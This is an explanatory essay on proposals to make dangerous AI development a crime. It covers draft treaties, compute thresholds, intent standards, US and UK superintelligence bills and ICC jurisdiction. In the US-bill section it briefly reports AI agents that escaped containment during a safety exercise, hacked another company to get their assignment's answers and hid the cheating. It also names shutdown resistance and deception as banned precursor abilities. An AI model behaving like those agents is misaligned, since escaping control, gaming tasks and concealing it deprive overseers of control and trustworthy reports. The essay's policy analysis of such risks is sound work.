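# A Global Crime of Dangerous AI Development: Could It Be Enforced, and Who Would Control the Enforcers?

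## The proposals and the law they build on

A global prohibition on dangerous AI development would be a rule of international law forbidding anyone, in any country, to build certain kinds of AI. Its main target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they want to build ASI. Since 2023, a fairly small group of researchers, campaigners and legislators has been drafting rules to stop them. The drafts include treaty text, domestic legislation and documents closer to manifestos, and they differ considerably on what would happen to a person who built prohibited AI anyway.

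### Why a national ban would not be enough

Advocates want the prohibition to cover every country because if one developer stops, others can continue. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that even if one brilliant scientist worked out how to control superintelligent systems, nobody could prevent another company or country from rushing ahead. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban.

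Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put rough numbers on the same worry. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for some twenty years. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures come from comparisons of national AI capabilities in 2025 and could be far off. The argument holds even if they are, because a halt that doesn't cover every country lasts only until the closest developer outside it catches up.

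Advocates also argue that ASI built anywhere endangers everyone, which would justify policing the whole world in a way that competition alone would not. AI systems get their goals from training rather than directly from engineers, and nobody can yet confidently predict how a system will act in situations unlike its training. Advocates think a system far more capable than people could disempower humanity from any country if its goals left out human survival. The MIRI team compares even one ASI built by a state outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A ban would therefore have to meet a much stricter standard than nuclear diplomacy has met. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, yet the treaty still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. By its supporters' own reasoning, an ASI ban with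 four such failures would have achieved nothing.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), but his argument depends less on AI escaping human control. He writes that many of the dangers would remain even if developers learned to make advanced AI do what people want. A handful of companies could absorb much of the economy, and major powers would respond if a rival were building AI that promised a decisive military advantage.

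Many people reject the claim that AI endangers everyone, or at least that the danger is urgent. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), and US President Donald Trump played down the risk in September 2026, as CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported. In a 2023 survey that the MIRI team cites, a large minority of respondents from top AI conferences (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues answer that a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Much of the dispute is over the size of the risk. A worldwide inspection system will seem a small burden to someone who puts the risk at one in ten, but it may seem more frightening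 than the technology to someone who puts it at one in a hundred thousand.

People on both sides of the debate accept the claim about competition. Some developers say they fear superintelligence but are taking part in its development because others are certain to build it.

### What there is to measure

A prohibition has to rest on something officials can measure before the damage is done, and nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before it is trained. The draft treaties therefore use the amount of computation in training as their measure, since more computation has generally produced more capable systems. A modern AI system is a neural network, which is essentially an enormous set of numbers called weights. In a training run, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network scores well on its tasks. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic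 steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

AI chips are processors that specialise in this arithmetic. The usual reference point is NVIDIA's H100, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in AI work. At that speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both draft treaties discussed below. A thousand would need just under twelve days, or a little over three weeks at a more realistic half of peak speed. Training on this scale therefore happens in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of chips and the power and cooling to run them.

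The advocates are confident that a ban is enforceable largely because of this hardware. Miotti points out that the data centres behind powerful AI use about as much electricity as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

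Developers had already crossed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took roughly four times as much computation. A training run just under the limit also yields a stronger system every year, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount.

### A crime, a duty to punish, or a promise between states

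If an engineer carries out a training run above an agreed limit, what happens next depends on the kind of law that sets the limit. Campaigners often use the words "ban", "treaty" and "crime" interchangeably, despite this difference.

If the run were an international crime, the engineer would be punishable under international law itself, even in a country whose own law allowed the work. Very few acts have this status. The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague that began work in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute, can try four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Building a dangerous machine is not an element of any of them, so a prosecutor would need either a new crime or a very broad reading of an existing one. The court would also need jurisdiction, the legal power to try a case, which it normally has only when the suspect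 is a national of a member state or the act took place on a member's territory. Even then, it acts only where states are unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely, a rule called complementarity. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, are not members.

A suppression treaty, such as the Hague Convention of 1970 on aircraft hijacking, works through national courts instead. Each state that joins the Convention must make hijacking a serious offence in its own law. If a suspect is found on its territory, the state must either extradite that person or pass the case to its own prosecutors. States ordinarily try crimes committed on their soil or by their own nationals, but a treaty of this type also lets a state prosecute someone because that person is on its territory. Under an AI version, any member state could arrest the engineer on arrival, and ordinary judges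 would try the case under a national statute.

An arms-control agreement can bind governments without making individuals criminally liable. Governments promise one another not to build or permit something, and they check on each other. If one breaks its promise, the others can demand an inspection, impose sanctions or take stronger measures, but they act against the government. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works this way. A scientist who helps a state break it commits no crime under the treaty, though the act may well be a crime under national law.

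Real treaties mix these types. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an arms-control agreement with inspectors and declared stockpiles, and it also requires each member to criminalize chemical weapons work by people under its jurisdiction. This mixture is the closest model for the most detailed AI proposal.

### Where the main texts fall

The earliest proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is entirely an arms control treaty. Each state would undertake to prohibit the civilian or military development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would regulate systems between 10²¹ FLOP and that ceiling, declare where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, and report suspected projects to the UN Security Council. They would later negotiate over an international agency to verify compliance. The operative articles define no criminal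 offence. Each state would choose its own "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty.

Aguirre's essay proposes a policy programme rather than a treaty, and it starts with national measures. It mainly calls for compulsory accounting of computation, hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and regulation that tightens with risk. It would also impose strict liability on developers of the most dangerous systems, who would have to pay for harm even if no one proved they were at fault. International agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would come later. Strict liability mainly compensates victims, so it would be of limited use against a catastrophe that left no one to sue.

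In June 2026, ControlAI called for a US prohibition and an international agreement on superintelligence. Member countries would prevent anyone from developing it on their territory, and would respond to non-member countries with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti does not mention a court or prison sentences.

The MIRI draft of November 2025 goes furthest towards punishing individuals, through national law. Under Article IX, each state would give a domestic agency the power to penalise researchers and organisations for restricted research, changing its statutes where necessary. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and heavy enough to deter. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues add that the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Article IX partly resembles a suppression treaty,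 but it includes no duty to extradite or prosecute. Its penalties are for restricted research. The draft also requires each state to ban training runs above the limit, but leaves the sanction open.

An international crime appears only in a footnote, where the MIRI team suggests that states might explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". The footnote doesn't draft an offence or assign a court. Current proposals mostly leave punishment to national law, and few involve an international court. The clearest criminal penalty is in a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which proposes up to 20 years in prison, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

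The MIRI draft has fifteen articles and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. Because better algorithms make limits on computation less effective, members would also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI and more efficient chips, but not medical and other specialised applications. Disputes would go to a council, initially made up of the two leading powers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council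 of fifteen instead. MIRI's *Summary* also describes protective actions against ASI projects, from sanctions up to military attack, and a right to withdraw on twelve months' notice. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

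As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed to any such ban. Public demand for one dates mainly from October 2025, when tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Miotti counts among its backers the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, formerly the top US military officer. Diplomats have pursued the more modest aim of managing risk. On 9 November 2026 France launched the Paris Call, whose signers promise common evaluation methods and incident reporting, and whose developer signatories also promise the means to shut down their own models. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies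 among the first signatories, but neither the United States nor China, and the declaration sets no ban, compute threshold or deadline. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a global framework for AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, and said the purpose was "not to stop innovation". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. In the United States, Trump gathered leading executives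 in September to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

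## What act would be the crime

Suppose an engineer helps to train a general-purpose AI model with 3×10²⁴ FLOP of computation and believes that the model is safe. The run would take a thousand H100s about ten weeks at half their peak speed. It would use three times the limit in both draft treaties, but somewhat less computation than the training of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download in early 2025. Whether she has committed a crime depends on which acts the drafters punish, what state of mind they require, and how far down a company's hierarchy they extend liability.

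### Harm, danger or a measurable act

A law against dangerous AI development would have to punish an act that comes before the harm. Lawmakers define most serious crimes by the harm done, so a murder charge needs a death. But if artificial superintelligence (ASI) caused the extinction its opponents fear, nobody would be left to prosecute, and the threat of prison would hardly deter a developer who expected either success or extinction.

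The drafters could make it a crime to create a danger, as reckless driving laws do. In a reckless driving case, the prosecutor has to prove that the driving was dangerous in the circumstances. For AI, a court would have to decide how likely a particular system was to escape human control, and experts' estimates of that differ enormously. Alternatively, the drafters could ban an act that officials can measure, as most countries ban driving above a set blood alcohol level. The prosecutor would then only have to prove that the defendant exceeded the limit. For AI, the obvious candidate is a training run above a compute threshold.

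The MIRI draft forbids the engineer's run because it is over the limit, whether or not she thinks it is safe. But the draft lets each state set the penalty for oversized runs, so she might go to prison in one member country and pay a fine in another. Under the compute-cap treaty proposed in 2023, her government would be in breach of the treaty, but she would not have committed an offence.

A numerical limit will catch some people who endangered nobody and miss some dangerous work, and it will miss more each year as algorithms improve. Its great advantage is certainty, because an engineer can calculate how many FLOP she will use before she starts, but she can't check in advance whether the finished system will be superintelligent. Certainty matters because, under the legality principle, a court may convict someone only under a clear law that existed before the act. Article 22 of the Rome Statute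 requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy, and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity.

### What the accused has to intend

Criminal lawyers rank guilty states of mind from most to least serious: intending a result, knowing that it will follow, recklessly running a known risk, and negligently overlooking a risk that one should have noticed. The Rome Statute is near the strict end of this ranking, since Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba interpreted the second condition as requiring near certainty, and held that recklessness was not enough.

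Hardly any AI developer would meet that standard for human extinction. Even an executive who privately put the chance of catastrophe at 25% would still expect things to go well, and the engineer expects no harm.

The main weakness of omnicide, a crime proposed by the philosopher Émile Torres, is that it requires an intent to destroy humanity. Torres treats it as distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and wants a separate convention on it because new technologies could let many states and private groups cause extinction on their own. Existing law does have a gap, since genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a plan to kill everyone alike fits that definition badly. But a crime of omnicide would cover a doomsday cult, or someone who wanted machines to replace people, and not the developers an AI ban is aimed at, who hope to build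 superintelligence safely.

A drafter can still cover them while requiring intent, if the required intent is to build ASI rather than to kill. The MIRI team's footnote on crimes against humanity does this by describing a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop ASI. Several companies have announced that aim, so intent would be easy to prove against their leaders, but harder against an engineer who thinks she is making a better coding assistant. The footnote would also greatly expand the existing crime, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. A judge bound by Article 22 could hardly treat a training run as such an attack.

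### Crimes of endangerment

Environmental lawyers have already tried to draft an international crime of causing danger. In 2021 an expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute. The crime would cover unlawful or wanton acts committed with the knowledge that there is a "substantial likelihood" they will cause severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term. The damage would not have to occur. The accused would only have to know that it was likely, a much lower standard than Article 30 would otherwise require.

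An AI crime on this pattern would be more useful than omnicide, but the panel's definition of "wanton" would complicate prosecutions. It requires reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. AI developers expect enormous benefits, including cures for diseases, and defence lawyers would call many witnesses to describe them. A prosecutor could answer that no benefit outweighs extinction, but the two sides would then be arguing about probabilities again. It would be easier to prove that the conduct was "unlawful". If a treaty or statute had already banned training runs above a certain size, the prosecutor could rely on the breach and would not have to weigh the benefits. She would still have to show that the accused knew of the danger, and the engineer would still go free.

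The political theorist Catriona McKinnon makes the fullest argument for a crime of endangering humanity. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) proposes an offence called postericide, which it defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity." The offence consists of creating or worsening what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would eliminate the species if it kept running, and the crime is complete even if nobody dies.

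For McKinnon, the wrong is what near extinction would do to the people living through it. They would lose human security, meaning reliable access to the things a decent life requires, and without it they could not enjoy their other rights. She therefore does not have to decide whether human extinction would be bad in itself, a question that philosophers dispute and criminal courts are badly placed to settle.

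The philosopher Larry May's theory of international criminal law would still exclude the offence. He argues that a rights violation harms humanity as a whole only when it targets people as members of a smaller group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, and a danger to everyone does not do this. McKinnon considers this requirement the weakest part of May's theory. She prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman that the horror of an international crime lies in the widespread violation of individuals' basic rights. A threat to all human beings plainly qualifies on that view, which seems the better one because it would be odd for a crime to become less international as the number of victims grew.

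To decide how dangerous the conduct must be, McKinnon borrows a test from another philosopher, Henry Shue. He holds that once the probability of a loss is above some minimum, people may ignore its exact value if three conditions are met. The possible loss must be massive. Its likelihood must be significant, in that the mechanism of the loss is well understood and the conditions for it are accumulating. And prevention must not cost too much, given the size of the loss and other demands on resources.

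Advocates of an AI ban would say that ASI easily passes this test, but the requirement of a well-understood mechanism is a serious obstacle. Global warming meets that requirement because physicists know how greenhouse gases trap heat. McKinnon herself lists AI among the technological dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory. Advocates can explain how a very capable system might come to threaten people, but no one has observed the process at full scale. Better evidence on how AI systems behave could close some of this gap. The cost condition is also open to dispute, and McKinnon does not discuss costs.

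She compares postericide to drunk driving, where the law bans the conduct itself and prosecutors need not show that a particular driver put anyone at risk. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because lawmakers based the alcohol limit on records of fatal accidents among drivers who had drunk different amounts. No comparable record exists for training runs, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is an informed guess.

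McKinnon's definition of recklessness requires the accused to be aware of the danger and of the reasons not to impose it. She describes this as a break with existing international crimes, which she says all require intention. That is slightly too strong, since the Rome Statute can hold a military commander responsible for crimes by his troops that he should have known about. The engineer, who sees no danger, would not be guilty under her standard, but a chief executive who has warned in public that AI might kill everyone and kept building it would be much easier to convict. Companies would therefore have a reason to avoid studying the risk or writing down their findings, because that evidence could be used against them in court.

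McKinnon leaves many questions open, including how groups commit the offence, which excuses should count, how to punish it and which real cases it would cover. She also gives two practical reasons why states might do better to leave the law unchanged. A new crime could weaken an already fragile system of international justice, and it could drive rich and powerful offenders to hide their work, which might increase the danger.

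### The American bill

The definition of superintelligence in Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill seems to have narrowed between its announcement on 3 September 2026 and its introduction on 23 September. The one-page summary released with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to meet the definition in the introduced text.

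Both versions have a second, alternative test, which a system meets if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The September summary says this includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and "undermining" could mean almost anything. The technology blogger Kunal Ganglani argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that, because meeting either test is enough, a model with no great general ability could qualify if it could design a pathogen. The bill's definition of superintelligence therefore covers much more than AI that substantially exceeds humans at everything.

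The bill also has rules that don't depend on how superintelligence is defined. Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would stop at once and resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

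Individuals who broke these rules would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains would let a court order the business to dissolve.

The engineer's run is less than a third of the size that triggers the pause, so its size would not make it illegal in the United States, although the same ten weeks of work would break the MIRI treaty. She could be guilty only if the finished model met one of the bill's definitions of dangerous ability.

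The engineer's state of mind would then matter. The sponsors' summary sets out penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, but does not mention what the accused must have known. When a criminal law leaves this out, American courts usually still require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the act a crime. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a man knew his rifle could fire automatically before they could convict him of having an unregistered machine gun. By analogy, prosecutors would have to prove that the engineer knew what her model could do. If she honestly thought it fell short of superintelligence, she would probably go free. Believing that a superintelligent model was safe would not help her, because the offence is building one, whether or not it is safe.

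Whether the models on sale in December 2026 would already be illegal depends on how the crime is worded and how a court reads it. Ganglani wrote in October that no current model comes close to general superhuman performance, and that the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. They do fail at such tasks, but they also beat most people at many mental tasks, including much of programming and mathematics. A prosecutor using the wording of 3 September could make a respectable case that they match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The introduced version is harder to satisfy. A court would need to decide whether "human" means an average adult or a leading specialist, and someone would have to list and count the domains. Today's models most likely fall short of a specialist, but the outcome is uncertain if the standard is an average adult. Nobody has shown that any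 of them could disempower humanity.

Another provision might decide the issue. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign to watch for, which is a much weaker rule. A ban would probably cover products that already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Those agents had the capacity to deceive. Self-modification is also a matter of degree, and Ganglani counts the automated search for better training settings, a routine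 part of AI development, as a weak form of it.

Some opponents of the bill don't reject its aim. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. Casar responded to the charge of overreach by saying that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hopes for. In response to those who prefer voluntary commitments, he said that no other industry works that way. Some people who could face prison under the law want it passed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supportive statements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill has been unlikely to pass from the start, and it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

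### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI drafted it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The report's account matches ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, on the main points: the definition, the controls on precursors, the new crimes and the duty to seek a worldwide ban. The details below are from the draft.

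The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It does not mention human-level intelligence, so a highly intelligent system without these abilities would be legal, while a narrow hacking tool might be illegal if it could get past the intelligence services and do enough damage. This definition may suit a criminal court better than the American one. Expert witnesses can test a system's ability to break into networks more easily than they can compare it with "human cognitive performance", although they would still have to predict what it could do to an army.

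A person would commit the main offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or facilitate its development, or by acting with "reckless disregard" to the risk of doing so. Both forms would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Deploying or operating such a system would also be a crime, as would work on automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems largely carry out themselves without a person approving each main stage.

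A trial would depend largely on a list of four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The list covers only what an AI system can do without meaningful human direction. If someone's work materially improves one of these skills, the court must presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution must then show that the person failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

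ControlAI's draft sets a lower bar than McKinnon's, because someone who never noticed the danger can be reckless if she gave it too little thought. This largely removes the incentive to avoid learning about the danger, but it also exposes people to a life sentence for something close to negligence.

The engineer's own case depends on what counts as an improvement. An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity for the skill, but the draft does not specify the baseline. A model trained from scratch starts with no abilities, so against that starting point nearly any competent general model has improved, even one much weaker than those that shops and offices already use. A court might instead compare it with existing models, in which case a run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP could well show no material improvement. A defence lawyer would challenge that ambiguity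 under the legality principle.

If the presumption applies, the engineer could still argue that a reasonable person would have gone ahead with such a modest run. She would have a fair chance, provided her employer had followed the official precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and not rewarding the model for precursor skills. If the employer had ignored those precautions and the lapse was closely connected with the risk, the court would treat her as reckless unless she produced evidence to the contrary.

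The draft also has a general defence for individuals, but it is narrow. She would have to show that she did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, that she could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and that she took all reasonable steps to avoid it. She also could not rely on a plan to keep a superintelligent system under control, because a court judging recklessness must disregard precautions that manage the risks of such a system instead of preventing its development.

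The Home Secretary would get wide powers to find offenders. Large suppliers of AI computing capacity would have to record who uses it, how much and, where they know, for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a crime would have to report it. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without showing the company the results. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop a particular activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no law.

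The government has declined to back the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers are exploring narrower measures against national security risks. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham supporting the bill, from more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

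### Whom to charge

Hundreds of people contribute to a large training run, and others supply the chips, electricity and money. McKinnon expects that only groups such as states and large companies could commit postericide, but international courts try individuals. Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits the ICC to human defendants, so it could not try a company.

One of McKinnon's imagined cases shows how hard it can be to identify the individual responsible. Scientists funded by an oil company develop a way to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Governments pay the company to use it. Decades later a financial crash ruins the company, the spraying stops, and temperatures rise sharply. McKinnon doesn't say who is guilty, and the answer isn't obvious.

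One possible solution is to model the law on the crime of aggression. Under the Rome Statute, only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit that crime, so ordinary soldiers are not liable for joining an illegal war. An AI version would apply to the executives who authorised a training run, but not to the engineers who worked on it. That seems fair to the engineers, and it targets the people with the power to stop the run. But engineers are often the first to know what a system can do, and a project can't continue if enough of them refuse to work on it. Exempting them from liability would give them less reason to refuse.

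Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence counts as having committed it. The judge considers the offender's role and seniority only at sentencing. To encourage people to come forward, the draft grants immunity to whistle-blowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach, and lighter treatment to those who help identify other offenders.

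For companies, the British draft sets a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if the offence continues. A developer that expected superintelligence to make it the richest company in history might pay the fine and carry on. Dissolution, the American penalty, is harder to treat as a business expense, but the staff could take what they know to new jobs, and the model weights could survive. The most useful sanction may be the British draft's requirement that the court confiscate the weights, code, data and hardware behind the offence and normally destroy them.

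Governments may be the most likely to build prohibited AI once private companies have stopped. ControlAI's draft expressly binds the Crown, so a British government laboratory would not be exempt. American courts generally presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, so a US ban would need to name federal agencies clearly to cover a military project.

The British offences would also require a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work to take place in the United Kingdom. The engineer might still be liable if she directed a run in Texas from an office in London, but she would not be if she moved to Texas.

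## Which courts could try it

Even a well-drafted crime needs a court with jurisdiction over the accused. If the engineer moves to Texas to avoid the British offences, a prosecutor elsewhere needs another legal basis for trying her. States could add a crime to the Rome Statute, sign a treaty that obliges national courts to act, claim universal jurisdiction, or apply their own laws abroad.

### Amending the Rome Statute

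Under Article 121 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), any of the ICC's 125 members can propose a new crime. The Assembly of States Parties, in which every member has a vote, first decides by simple majority whether to take up the proposal. If the members can't then reach a consensus, adoption requires two-thirds of all members, currently 84 states.

Adopting a new crime does not by itself bind any member of the Court. Most changes to the Statute take effect for every member once seven-eighths of them have ratified, but under Article 121(5) a new crime applies only to members that accept it, starting a year after they deposit their acceptance. If a member has not accepted, the Court may not try the crime when that member's nationals commit it, or when anyone commits it on that member's territory. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry could therefore stay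 in the Court without ratifying the new crime.

Article 12 would also require that the crime be committed on a member state's territory or by one of its nationals. If France accepted an AI crime and the United Kingdom did not, the Court could try a French executive who ran a prohibited project in Texas, but not a British engineer who worked on such a project at a data centre in France.

Read literally, Article 121(5) would let the Court prosecute an American engineer at the same French data centre, though not the Briton. It protects the nationals of members that have not accepted a new crime, but it does not mention states that never joined the Court. In 2010, when members extended the war crimes of using poison and expanding bullets to civil wars, they recorded their understanding that non-member states would get the same exemption. If they did so again for AI, the Court could not prosecute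 the American in France. Nor could it prosecute the French executive in Texas, because the exemption covers crimes committed on a state's territory as well as those committed by its nationals.

The United States wants to go further. According to Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026), it has announced sanctions against the Court in a dispute over jurisdiction and is demanding an amendment that would exempt citizens of non-party states from every crime in the Statute, wherever they act. In December 2026 the Court's members agreed to talk to Washington but did not adopt its demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders, Reuters reported in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026).

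The UN Security Council can refer a situation in any country to the prosecutor, even without the links that Article 12 otherwise requires. It did this for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, although neither Sudan nor Libya had joined the court. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto a referral, as Russia and China did for Syria in 2014. The United States and China could protect their own AI developers in the same way.

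The campaign to make ecocide a crime gives an idea of how long it can take to create a new international crime. ICC Forum's *Why the IEPs Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work* traces the idea to the outcry over Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed on Vietnam. *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the crime on 9 September 2024, three years after the expert panel's draft. The Assembly's working group on amendments met only twice that year. In November 2026, Mehta's *Criminalising Catastrophe* (2026) still described ecocide as a proposal, and by then there was a competing plan to add "environmental destruction" to the list of crimes against humanity.

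Efforts to criminalize ecocide have made more progress in national law. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026 and that Croatia's government sent a similar proposal to parliament two weeks later. However, the ICC Forum article found no reported convictions under any national ecocide law.

Ratification takes years too. The members adopted a definition of the crime of aggression in 2010, and by November 2024 only 46 had ratified it, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024). In July 2025 the members considered giving the Court the same jurisdiction over aggression as over its other crimes. GIPA's *Outcome of the Special Session*, an account by campaigners for the change, says most of the states present were in favour, but France, the United Kingdom, Canada,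 New Zealand and Japan were among those that blocked it. The Assembly will hold its next special session in 2029 and has planned a meeting of at most two days in 2027 to take stock.

The compute limit in an AI crime, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have to come down as algorithms improve. If the Statute itself set the limit, every reduction would need another amendment and round of ratifications. Drafters could instead put the limit in the Elements of Crimes, a companion document that members can change by a two-thirds vote without ratification. But the Elements only help judges interpret the crimes and must be consistent with the Statute, so a defendant could challenge a limit that appeared nowhere else. It would be safer for the Statute to punish serious breaches of limits set by a separate AI treaty, but states would then have to negotiate that treaty as well.

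### A treaty for national courts to enforce

A suppression treaty could work without the ICC, because national courts would try the suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial example. Article VII requires each of its 193 members to criminalize banned conduct by anyone on its territory and by its own nationals anywhere in the world. But the Convention doesn't oblige a member to arrest a foreigner who made nerve gas abroad and later visits.

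The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group that studied chemical and biological weapons, drafted a convention in the late 1990s to close this gap. The draft would have made it an international crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer or use such weapons, or to order or substantially assist those acts. A member state that found a suspect on its territory would have had to extradite or prosecute them, whatever their nationality, and official rank would have been no defence. Governments never turned the draft into a treaty, but it is probably the best available model for an AI crime because it punishes development as well as use and covers scientists, suppliers and political leaders.

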